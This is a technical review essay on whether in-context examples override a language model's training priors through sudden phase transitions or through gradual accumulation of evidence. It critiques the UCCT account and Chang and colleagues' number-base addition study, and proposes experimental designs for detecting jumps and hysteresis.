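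Park and colleagues call the analogy to percolation "still loose", because their graphs are small and a proper test would need sizes that differ by at least a factor of 100. The analogy is also hard to apply to a random walk, because the links a walk reveals are connected from the start. They could form separate pieces only if the model fails to register some of them. For rings, Park and colleagues used random pairs of neighbours instead, which can leave separate pieces, but percolation on a ring has no critical density short of having every link.

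The power law is weak evidence too, because a smooth process can produce one. Suppose a model succeeds whenever the current word has appeared before. If words appear at random on a graph with n nodes, the chance of this after l words is

1 - (1 - 1/n)^l

which is close to 1 - exp(-l/n). The context needed to reach any given score then grows in proportion to n, but the curve is equally smooth at every size. Park and colleagues tested this formula, along with a version that requires two earlier appearances, and neither matched Llama's curve on a 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. Their objection to simple copying is therefore reasonable, but it rests on the shape of the curve and not on the power law. Nor does the fitted corner prove a kink, since two straight lines with different slopes always meet at one.

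### A new order for the days of the week

Language models represent the days of the week as a circle in calendar order. In one experiment, Park and colleagues placed the days in shuffled order around a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it, so the examples conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but this tendency dropped quickly and then faded slowly while predictions based on the new ring took over. Inside the model, however, the calendar still occupied the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The examples had changed the answers without erasing the old structure, which fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that models remain less certain about flipped labels even when they follow them.

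The calendar's share of the probability dropped before the new ring had gained much, so other predictions must have held the remaining probability for a while. This is hard to explain with the simplest gradual account, in which there are only two hypotheses and the new ring should gain whatever the calendar loses. Krishna Kumar's results on news topics showed something similar.

### Copying links or learning the graph

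In the graph task, a valid answer has often already appeared in the prompt, a weakness that the arithmetic tests can avoid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply from 2026, argues that copying by induction heads is enough to do the task. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so repeating that word after "apple" is always a valid step. Switching off these heads substantially reduced performance.

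Park and colleagues' test of copying doesn't rule this out, because they assumed that a word becomes fully usable after one or two appearances, but the influence of the copying heads might grow with each repetition. Still, the geometry seems to have some effect on the output. When they shifted a word's representation to another word's place on the ring, the probability of that second word's neighbours rose from 20% to 60%. A random shift left it at 19%. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

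Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that models do both. They mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the mixture was equal, Llama-3.1-8B represented both graphs at once, in separate directions. Copying a late-layer activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also moved the predictions towards the grid, even for links that were not in the ring prompt.

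The separate directions are their best evidence, since copying local links would probably blend the two graphs. The transferred activation is less convincing because it came from a prompt that contained a walk on the grid, so it could carry a prediction the model had made there by copying. One of their own measurements also suggests that the match to the graph got worse with more context. Average energy, which is lower when the match is better, rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, with a spread of 0.076.

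Kowalyshyn and colleagues call Park's result a sharp phase transition, but they fit accuracy on the same task with a smooth S-shaped formula adapted from the belief dynamics model. In their fits, the grid needed more context than the ring, which they attribute to a prior against more complex graphs. But copying would also be easier on the ring, because a random walk there returns to recent words more often. They compared only smooth formulas, so we can't tell from their results whether one with a kink would fit better.

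A reorganised representation may also be less useful than it looks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use this kind of geometry flexibly. It also reports that, for some combinations of model and graph, the geometry forms early and then degrades as the context grows.

### Random and repeating sequences

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and related models with even simpler prompts, sequences of two symbols like the results of coin flips. As the sequences got longer, the models' output changed sharply from seemingly random symbols to exact repetition of a pattern.

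A gradual process could also produce this. Suppose the sequence repeats a fixed pattern such as 011. Each symbol has a probability of one half under a fair coin and one under the pattern, so each symbol doubles the odds of the pattern, adding 0.69 to its log-odds. If the prior odds are a million to one against the pattern, the two hypotheses are equally likely after about 20 symbols. The probability of the pattern rises from 10% to 90% over about six symbols around that point.

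Generated text can make the switch look even sharper. Each symbol the model writes becomes part of its context, so a few symbols that happen to fit the pattern make further repetition more likely. An experimenter can avoid this feedback by recording the probability of the next symbol at each length of the original sequence, before the model writes anything.

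## How to tell a jump from a steep smooth curve

The number of examples is a whole number, so a graph of one model's answers consists of separate points, and either a jump or a steep smooth curve could connect any two of them. Researchers can, however, measure how much each added example changes the log-odds. If successive examples add 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the evidence is accumulating gradually. If they add 0.8, 0.9, 5.0 and 0.7, the third example had a much larger effect than the others. Several common choices in scoring, sampling and averaging can make the first pattern look like the second, or hide the second. If a jump remains after every check, showing that it is a phase transition still requires the comparison across system sizes described in the previous section.

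### Record probabilities as well as answers

Suppose only two answers are plausible, the log-odds start at -3.6, and each example adds 0.8. The last column below shows the output under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the examples' answer | Greedy output follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3.6 | 3% | Prior |
| 2 | -2.0 | 12% | Prior |
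| 4 | -0.4 | 40% | Prior |
| 5 | 0.4 | 60% | Examples |
| 6 | 1.2 | 77% | Examples |
| 8 | 2.8 | 94% | Examples |

The printed answer changes completely between four and five examples, although the fifth example added no more evidence than the others. The flip described earlier, from 49% to 51%, requires a change of only 0.08 in log-odds.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, has a similar effect. For one-token answers, the software divides the log-odds by the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 doubles them, which halves the transition width. As the temperature approaches 0, the curve approaches a perfect step, even though the network computes the same scores. Experimenters should therefore read the probabilities directly or, if they can't, sample at a temperature of 1.

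Researchers should also record the probability of the whole answer that the examples support, the probability of the answer the model learned in training, and the probability left over for all other answers. Otherwise a fall in one answer's probability could look like a rise in the other's. Because sampling usually misses very unlikely answers, the early part of a sampled curve will look flat and the first visible rise will look sudden.

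When a model reasons in writing, it has usually settled on one rule before it gives its final answer. The answer's probability in any single run will therefore be near 0 or 100%, so the useful measure is the share of many independent runs that end in each answer.

### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues made the scoring problem widely known in 2023. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scores. One gives full credit when the correct multiple-choice option is the most likely, and the other when the output matches the target exactly. The jumps disappeared when they re-scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

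Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance when tested on more problems. They produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable ways to score them. However, they varied model size, and their arithmetic prompts always contained two examples. The same distortion can occur when the number of examples varies, but their results don't show that it explains any particular override.

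*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the best evidence that tipping points are not just artifacts of scoring, because it found one that remained under continuous scoring. On eight of its 12 datasets, performance improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, so the curve bends at the tipping point rather than jumping.

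*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the original criticism was aimed at unpredictability and did not rule out all-or-nothing scores. A user may reasonably care only whether the printed answer is right, and that can change suddenly, but it doesn't follow that the underlying process changed just as suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* accepts the criticism of accuracy scores but reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous measurements taken inside the model.

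### Choose the numbers of examples and their order

An experiment should test every number of examples from 0 to about 16. If it tests only 2 and 4, we can't tell whether a change came entirely from one of the two added examples or was spread over both. Beyond 16, equal ratios (such as 23, 32, 45, 64, 91 and 128) are more efficient than equal steps. The main smooth curves differ most over wide ranges, and going from 64 examples to 65 will rarely reveal much.

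Each series should add one example at a time to the same list. The experimenter should repeat this with many lists and also run each list in reverse. If the log-odds jump whenever "9 - 1 = 10" is added, wherever it comes in the list, that example probably carries a lot of evidence, perhaps because it rules out a rival rule. If the jump always comes with the fourth example, whichever example that is, the number of examples is a better explanation.

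Adding examples at the end of the list also changes which example is next to the question, and models often give recent examples more weight. Some series should therefore add new examples at the front, so that the last one stays the same.

### Keep a separate curve for each question

An average over many questions can rise smoothly even when each question jumps. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, the rate at which the model follows the examples jumps from 0% to 100% at a single number of examples. Three questions are at 100% before any examples are given, the first example flips three more, and the next seven flip 6, 11, 17, 20, 17, 11 and 6. The average rate with zero to eight examples is then 3%, 6%, 12%, 23%, 40%, 60%, 77%, 88% and 94%, which matches the smooth curve in the table above to the nearest percentage point.

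The two cases are easy to tell apart before averaging across questions. At four examples, the smooth model gives the examples' answer a probability of 40% on every question, while the jumping model gives it 100% on 40 questions and 0% on the other 60. Sampling one answer per question would not reveal the difference, because each answer would be either right or wrong in both cases.

Averaging over training runs can also make jumps look gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes jumps in which models trained from different random seeds fall into two separate clusters, while the curve for the whole population rises gradually. For overrides, Bigelow and colleagues' formula fit averages better than individual curves, which could mean that the individual curves are more abrupt than the formula allows, or only that they are noisy.

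Any noisy curve has a largest increase, which will look special if it is picked out afterwards. A fair test would locate the largest increase in each question's curve using half of the example lists, then measure the increase at the same k in the other half. A real jump tied to the number of examples should still be there, whereas a chance fluctuation should shrink to the size of the neighbouring increases.

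### Fit several curves and predict new data

At least four curves are worth comparing.

| Curve | Log-odds after k examples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One constant below a threshold, another above it | All the change comes at once |
| Logistic in k | b + ek | Every example adds the same amount |
| Logistic in log k | b + c ln k | Every doubling adds the same amount |
| Power law | b + γk^(1-α) | Evidence grows at a rate set by α |

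The power law is the curve from the belief dynamics model, and it includes the first logistic as the case where α is 0. As α approaches 1, it becomes almost the same as the second logistic, provided b and γ adjust to match. For positive c, the logistic in log k gives a probability of exactly zero at k = 0, so it can describe a curve from the first example onwards but can't include a measured prior.

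All four curves should allow a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100%. If 2% of answers are always in the wrong format, a curve forced towards 100% will bend to fit those errors, and its estimated slope will be wrong. A steep enough logistic curve is indistinguishable from a step on whole-number data. So if the step fits best, the experimenter should report the widest transition consistent with the data, rather than a width of zero.

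The curves should be compared on data that was not used to fit them. The held-out data should include whole questions and whole example lists, as well as some values of k, including the largest ones and some near the threshold. A suitable score is the average of -ln p, where p is the probability the curve assigned to the answer the model produced. This score heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

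The number-base study by Chang and colleagues shows why a fit on its own proves little. Their logistic in log k rises too slowly to match their results. The curve requires nine times as many examples for 90% success as for 50%, but for base eight they report 2.31 examples for 90% and 1.83 for 50%, a ratio of about 1.3. For base ten, they report a 90% point of 0.64 examples and a width of 1.21 from 10% to 90%. This puts the 10% point at -0.57 examples, where log k is undefined.

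### UCCT's accuracy table

Chang (2026) provides the most direct published evidence about how UCCT's overrides develop, having varied the number of examples on problems with redefined operators. The log-odds in brackets are calculated from his accuracies. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 45% (-0.2) | 92% (2.4) | 98% (3.9) | 100% |
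| GPT-4-Turbo | 0% | 52% (0.1) | 95% (2.9) | 99% (4.6) | 100% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0% | 48% (-0.1) | 90% (2.2) | 97% (3.5) | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 12% (-2.0) | 35% (-0.6) | 72% (0.9) | 88% (2.0) |

GPT-3.5 is the most informative model because four of its five scores are well away from 0% and 100%. Successive doublings of the number of examples, k, raised its log-odds by 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0, so the log-odds rose almost linearly with log k. A line fitted to all four points matches each accuracy to within about four percentage points.

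A small held-out test supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5's scores at one and two examples determine both parameters of either logistic curve, so its scores at four and eight can test the predictions. If each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, the curve predicts 89% at four examples and over 99.9% at eight. If each doubling adds the same amount, it predicts 68% and 89%. The reported scores are 72% and 88%. They therefore fit much better if each additional example adds less evidence than the last, though averaging over easy and hard problems could produce the same slowdown.

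GPT-4 changes much faster. Its largest measured gain comes from the second example, which raises accuracy by 47 points and the log-odds by 2.6. This is the table's best candidate for a jump, but the first example raises accuracy by almost as much, 45 points. In the other two strong models, the first example raises accuracy more than the second does.

The first example's effect on the log-odds is unknown because the starting score is 0%. Chang doesn't report how many problems he used, but if there were 100, a true starting rate as high as 3% could have produced no successes. That rate has log-odds of about -3.5, so the first example would have added roughly 3.3, more than the second. A lower starting rate would make the first example's contribution even larger. So the second example doesn't stand out from its neighbours as a jump should.

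However, the table can't exclude a jump either. It has no error bars, and with 100 problems the 95% margin on GPT-4's 45% would be about ten points either way. It also has no result for three examples, where GPT-3.5 probably passed 50%. The averages are consistent with GPT-4 switching abruptly on every problem, at the first example for 45% of problems, at the second for 47% and later for the remaining 8%. They fit equally well if GPT-4 had a 45% chance of following a single example on every problem.

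The reversal that UCCT predicts does not appear by k = 8, so a search for it should continue to hundreds of examples and sort the errors by type. If the model has reverted to what it learned in training, it should answer 8 - 3 with 5. Scattered wrong answers would suggest instead that the long prompt had made the model less reliable. Replacing most of the examples with irrelevant text of the same length would test this second explanation.

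### Instability near the midpoint

Chang found that paraphrasing changed answers most in the middle of the transition, but any choice between two answers varies most there anyway.

Paraphrasing adds to this ordinary variation, but its effect is also largest near 50%. If a change of wording moves the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction, a probability of 50% would range from 38% to 62%, while 5% would range only from 3% to 8%. A model that accumulates evidence smoothly would therefore look least stable at the threshold.

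Ordinary variation doesn't explain all of Chang's results. It is symmetrical, so the prior-dominated and example-dominated ends should be about equally stable, but he rates instability "high" at the prior-dominated end and "low" at the other. Wording may matter more when a prompt contains few examples, or his low-accuracy group may include scores closer to 50% than his high-accuracy group does. Neither explanation involves a critical point, and we can't choose between them because Chang reports only verbal ratings, without numbers.

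Measuring the spread in log-odds would give a better test. The experimenter could write 20 paraphrases of each prompt, record the log-odds for each and calculate their standard deviation at every k. If paraphrasing just shifts a smooth curve, the standard deviation should stay roughly level as examples accumulate. Critical fluctuations should make it rise near the threshold and fall afterwards. Near a real jump, the log-odds should also fall into two distinct groups, with few values in between.

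### Testing for hysteresis

UCCT also predicts hysteresis, meaning that switching the model back takes more than the original switch would suggest. The fine-tuning results that Chang and colleagues cite do not test this, because no one tried to switch the model back.

A prompt-based test would give the model altered examples, such as "7 - 4 = 11", until it followed them, and then add ordinary subtraction examples one at a time. With the earlier figures of -3.6 for the prior and 0.8 for each example, the model switches to the new rule after 4.5 altered examples. After ten, its log-odds for the new rule are 4.4. If ordinary examples carry equal weight, 5.5 of them bring the log-odds back to zero. The altered examples then outnumber the ordinary ones by 4.5, as they did at the first switch. With hysteresis, the model would need more than 5.5 ordinary examples to switch back.

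Recency has the opposite effect and can be very strong. If each new example reduces the weight of every earlier one by 10%, the same model returns to ordinary subtraction after about 1.2 counterexamples. An effect that large would hide a modest amount of hysteresis, which may be why Kossen and colleagues found none in their label-switching test.

So the experimenter has to measure recency first. Prompts that place a few counterexamples at different positions in a long list would show how much weight an example has at each position. The experimenter can then use those weights to predict where the model will switch rules, both when altered examples come before ordinary ones and when they come after. Any preference for the earlier rule that the weights don't predict would be hysteresis. The weights have to come from a separate set of prompts, because a flexible enough recency curve fitted to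 the hysteresis test itself could hide the hysteresis.

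## Whether measured prior strength predicts the number of examples needed

A theory of how examples override training should predict how many examples a task will need. Chang presents UCCT as such a theory and calls anchoring strength "empirically testable" because researchers can estimate each of its terms from observations. The most direct attempt is a 2025 study of addition in three number bases. In the August version of their paper, Chang and colleagues list measured values of support and mismatch beside the thresholds those values should explain, so readers can check the arithmetic.

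### The number-base study

Chang and colleagues tested Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on two-digit addition in bases 10, 8 and 9. They chose these bases because training text contains some of them much more often than others. Base 10 is used almost everywhere, base 8 appears in UNIX file permissions and low-level programming, and base 9 is rare outside recreational mathematics. A search of CommonCrawl, a large archive of web pages, supported this ranking.

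Each problem had a tag naming its base, as in "[base=8] 54 + 13 = ?". The researchers put k randomly drawn examples before each problem, measured accuracy on 250 new problems per base, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results.

| Base | Threshold (k50) | Width, 10% to 90% | 90% point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 94.8% |
| 8 | 1.83 | 2.05 | 2.31 | 92.4% |
| 9 | 2.91 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 89.7% |

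Phi-4 needed more examples for rarer bases, as UCCT predicts. However, three thresholds would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and decimal was expected to need the fewest examples anyway. The comparison between bases eight and nine is more informative, because base eight needed about one example fewer, a difference well outside the reported margins of 0.12 and 0.18.

The base-ten threshold of 0.28 examples is doubtful. A value above zero means Phi-4 got fewer than half of the decimal problems right without examples, which is surprising for sums like 54 + 13. The tag or the expected answer format may have confused it. The fitted curve may also be responsible, because a logistic in log k gives 0% at k = 0 regardless of the model's actual accuracy. No prompt contains a fraction of an example, so the threshold depends entirely on the shape of the curve between zero and one.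 The tenfold difference between base ten and base nine, which Chang and colleagues treat as their main quantitative result, depends on this threshold.

The transition widths don't suggest an abrupt switch either. In base nine, accuracy took 3.74 examples to rise from 10% to 90%, which is more than the threshold for that base. Chang and colleagues say that familiar bases have sharper transitions, and base ten does have the narrowest one when width is measured in examples. But its width is 4.3 times its threshold, compared with 1.1 times for base eight and 1.3 times for base nine.

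### Checking the formula

The August paper makes two predictions about the thresholds. The first is that the log-odds of success equal support minus mismatch plus log k. (The definition of anchoring strength subtracts log k, but the fitted curve adds it.) The second is that the threshold is proportional to mismatch divided by support. The first two rows below give the reported measurements, and the next three are calculated from them.

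| | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 12.69 | 9.67 | 9.62 |
| Mismatch | 15.17 | 12.14 | 12.10 |
| Support minus mismatch | -2.48 | -2.47 | -2.48 |
| Mismatch divided by support | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Threshold predicted by the fitted formula | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Reported threshold | 0.28 | 1.83 | 2.91 |

Support minus mismatch is nearly the same in all three bases, so the formula predicts the same threshold for each, about 12 examples. The prediction is even worse with the minus sign from the definition, because success would start at 8% with one example and fall as examples are added, never reaching 50%.

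The ratio predicts the number of examples no better. It differs by about 5% between bases ten and nine, so if base ten needs 0.28 examples, base nine should need 0.29. Chang and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference in thresholds to a tenfold advantage in support, but the advantage they measured was 32%. Support also fails to separate bases eight and nine, the only comparison whose outcome was in doubt, because the two values differ by 0.05 and each has a margin of about 0.7. The researchers suggest that the similarity reflects "threshold effects" in how patterns form, but if so, the measure of support cannot explain why base nine needed 59% more examples.

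Phi-4 needed the fewest examples in base ten, where mismatch is highest, but under UCCT higher mismatch should make a task harder. The paper defines mismatch as 1 minus a cosine, so it can't exceed 2, yet the reported values range from 12 to 15. The researchers may have used a different distance or rescaled it without saying so. The formula would still fail with permissible values, because even at the maximum mismatch of 2, the score with one example would be at least 7.6 in every base, which implies a success rate above 99.9%.

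The mismatch in the curve's shape, described earlier for base eight, occurs in all three bases. Under the formula, the 90% point should be nine times the threshold, but the reported ratios are 2.3 for base ten and 1.3 for bases eight and nine. In base nine, a curve of the stated form with its midpoint at 2.91 examples would reach only 57% at 3.84 examples, where the table gives 90%. The formula fixes the slope at 1, but matching the reported ratios would take slopes of roughly 2.7 for base ten, 9.4 for base eight and 7.9 for base nine. Chang and colleagues may have let the slope vary when they fitted the data.

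Letting the slope vary doesn't make the columns consistent with one another either. In base nine, subtracting the width from the 90% point puts the 10% point at 0.10 examples. Accuracy would then need 2.8 examples to rise from 10% to 50% but only 0.9 to rise from 50% to 90%. An ordinary logistic in k needs the same number of examples for both halves, and a logistic in log k needs more for the upper half. Floors and ceilings could account for some of this mismatch, but the paper gives none.

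Support and mismatch may not share a scale, so a defender could give them separate weights. But a perfect fit to three bases would be uninformative, because two weights and a constant can reproduce almost any three thresholds. The weights would also depend heavily on the differences between bases eight and nine, which are smaller than the measurement error.

The thresholds are still ordered by familiarity, but the formula that was supposed to produce that order fails. The abstract of the November version still states that the thresholds are ordered, and that the thresholds and patterns of transfer between bases track support, mismatch and S, although in the August measurements they do not track S at all.

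### Override or unfamiliarity

It is also doubtful whether the study tested overriding. The tag states which base applies, so a model that follows instructions should adopt base nine before it sees any examples. The examples may then mostly help it carry out an unfamiliar procedure. In the altered minus-sign prompt, by contrast, only the examples reveal the new rule.

A sum with no carry in base eight or base nine has the same written answer in decimal. Chang and colleagues' sample problem, 54 + 13, is 67 in both base eight and base ten, although they say their design prevents decimal knowledge from transferring directly. In each of bases eight and nine, about 24% of problems with randomly drawn two-digit numbers need no carry, so a model that added in decimal regardless of the tag would score about 24%. If Phi-4 did this without examples, its accuracy would already have been above the 10%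 at which the reported width begins.

A prompt with one random worked example has a 24% chance of containing nothing that distinguishes base nine from decimal, and a prompt with two has a 6% chance. Averaging over random prompts would therefore make the curve more gradual even if the model switched completely on its first informative example.

Plain accuracy also treats both decimal answers and carrying mistakes simply as errors, as it did in the older base-nine tests. Counting the two separately would show whether the examples mainly overrode the model's decimal habit or reduced its carrying mistakes.

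The comparison between bases eight and nine also varies the model's familiarity with the new procedure, not the strength of the opposing prior, which is decimal addition in both cases. In base ten, the examples agree with that prior, so there is nothing to override. The results may show that familiar procedures need fewer examples, but they can't show how many more examples a stronger opposing prior would require.

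A few changes would make the study more useful. Adding base seven would help separate familiarity from distance to ten, because base eight should be easier than bases seven and nine if exposure to octal numbers is what matters. Removing the tag would make the task a real override, since "27 + 62 = 100" is false in decimal and the model would have to infer another base. Every example and test problem should then require a carry.

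### Why the cross-base losses are interference

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-4 on each base separately, using 1,000 problems per base. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training on base eight or nine lowered accuracy in the other bases by 15.3 to 28.7 percentage points, while training on base ten lowered it by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Chang and colleagues take this asymmetry as confirmation that the model shows hysteresis.

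Machine-learning researchers usually call this kind of loss interference or forgetting. It happens because training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use. The asymmetry has a simple explanation that involves no threshold. Training adjusts a model roughly in proportion to its errors, so a model that already adds well in decimal changes little when it trains on more decimal sums. Training on base nine requires larger changes, which do more damage to other tasks. Comparing the size of the trained matrices across bases would test this explanation, as would scaling them to the same size before measuring the losses.

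An experimenter could test for hysteresis in fine-tuning by training a model on base-nine problems until its decimal accuracy fell to some level, then training it on decimal problems until that accuracy recovered, and comparing the amounts of training. Even a clear difference would be evidence about changes to weights, not about examples in a prompt.

Chang and colleagues use the idea of mismatch loosely to explain their results with written reasoning. When the training problems included four-step solutions, interference between bases fell by about 40% and two-digit accuracy rose by 8.3 points on average, but four-digit accuracy fell by 12.7 points. They attribute the smaller interference to reasoning steps reducing mismatch across bases, and the four-digit losses to those steps increasing mismatch for longer numbers. Both explanations could be true, but the paper reports no measurement of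 either change in mismatch. Overtraining on a two-digit template would explain the four-digit losses without mismatch.

### Evidence from layers and images

In UCCT's layer-wise study, Chang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B on 25 reasoning tasks. At every layer, they measured how close the examples were to one another (support) and how far they were from the instruction (mismatch).

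Support followed a U shape through the network. Examples were similar at the input because they shared vocabulary and format, became less similar in the middle layers as the model processed their particular content, and became more similar again near the output. Mismatch was higher for abstract tasks such as logic puzzles than for arithmetic or translation. The paper interprets the U as three stages, enrichment, abstraction and standardization, but many networks that turn varied inputs into a common output format might produce the same shape. Like the "critical layer" in the flipped-label tests, the U concerns depth in the network, not the number of examples.

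The August introduction also says that the depth at which the trajectory bends predicts task success with an R² of 0.84, or 84% of the variation. The results section and the appendix on trajectories do not explain the calculation. Task success is also a different outcome from the number of examples needed.

According to the abstract of the November version, Chang and colleagues found that the peak anchoring strength across layers and the area of the trajectory predict few-shot thresholds. This result comes closest to the evidence UCCT requires. Its value depends on whether the prediction holds for tasks that weren't used to fit it, and whether it predicts thresholds better than a simpler measure such as zero-shot accuracy. The August measures also require examples in the prompt, because they compare the examples' representations. Such a score can summarise how a model responds to a prompt,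 but it doesn't measure the prior before examples are added.

The image tests provide even less evidence about thresholds. In the August demonstration, four labelled cat photographs lead to reliable recognition of another cat. The paper calls this a phase transition but reports no results for one, two or three photographs. In the accompanying diagram, the label "cat" has become linked to four visual patterns, and a new image activates three patterns, two of which match. This kind of overlap increases gradually. The CLIP result described earlier, in which cat photographs also captured most other animals, shows which images the model groups together. Neither test gives the model examples that contradict what it learned in training.

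### A test that predicts thresholds in advance

A fair test would measure the prior for each item first, then publish the predicted number of examples needed to override it before running any prompt with examples. The test could vary the prior by redefining two dozen operators to mean addition, choosing operators whose usual meanings differ in strength, from the minus sign to less common ones such as % for the remainder after division. Every operator would appear with the same pairs of numbers, chosen so that addition and the usual meaning always give different answers.

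For each operator, the experimenter would record the zero-shot log-odds of the sum against the usual answer, in the same format as the later prompts. The log-odds should be averaged over many pairs of numbers, because a model may give a particular sum, such as 11, a little probability for reasons unrelated to addition. The measure should reflect the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Owusu and Feldman, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confident Llama and Qwen models resisted irrelevant numbers in a prompt whether or not the models were right. Irrelevant numbers are not worked examples, so this finding is only a reason to measure confidence, but it means that an operator the model misunderstands could still have a strong prior.

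The experimenter would then use half of the operators to estimate how the evidence grows with k, and predict thresholds for the other half. The table gives the predictions of three rules, with widths in brackets. Each rule is adjusted so that an operator starting at -3 has a threshold of two examples. The last column applies the August formula with its plus sign, and assumes that each unit of prior log-odds counts as one unit of mismatch.

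| Zero-shot log-odds | Every example adds 1.5 | Evidence grows as the square root of k | August formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 2 (2.9) | 2 (5.9) | 2 (18) |
| -6 | 4 (2.9) | 8 (11.7) | 40 (357) |
| -9 | 6 (2.9) | 18 (17.6) | 807 (about 7,200) |

The first two rules are versions of the gradual account, one in which every example adds the same amount of evidence and one in which each example adds less than the one before. Only the second predicts a wider curve as the prior gets stronger. The August formula is the extreme case, in which tripling the prior deficit multiplies the threshold by about 400. A version of UCCT in which the higher score always determines the answer to a prompt predicts a width of zero for every item, wherever the threshold falls.

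The predicted thresholds should match the observed ones in number of examples, because the two could correlate nearly perfectly even if every prediction were ten times too large. The predictions should also outperform two simple baselines, one that gives every operator the average threshold and one that ranks operators by how often they appear in text.

A failed prediction could also be informative, because the prior might apply to the rule or to each individual answer. In the test with capitals and largest cities proposed earlier, a model that infers the rule and then applies it should switch on all countries at about the same k. A model that compares Toronto with Ottawa directly should switch later for countries where its prior is stronger. Zero-shot log-odds for each country would predict the thresholds in the second case but not the first. The two possibilities are harder to separate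 with operators, because changing the operator changes the priors for both the rule and its answers.

Strong models may switch within two examples, which leaves no room for thresholds to differ. Weakening the evidence would spread the thresholds out. If a random quarter of the examples used each operator in its ordinary sense, the net evidence per example would halve on the simplest gradual account. Thresholds of 2, 4 and 6 would become 4, 8 and 12, and the width would double from 2.9 to 5.9. The experimenter could also record these predictions in advance.
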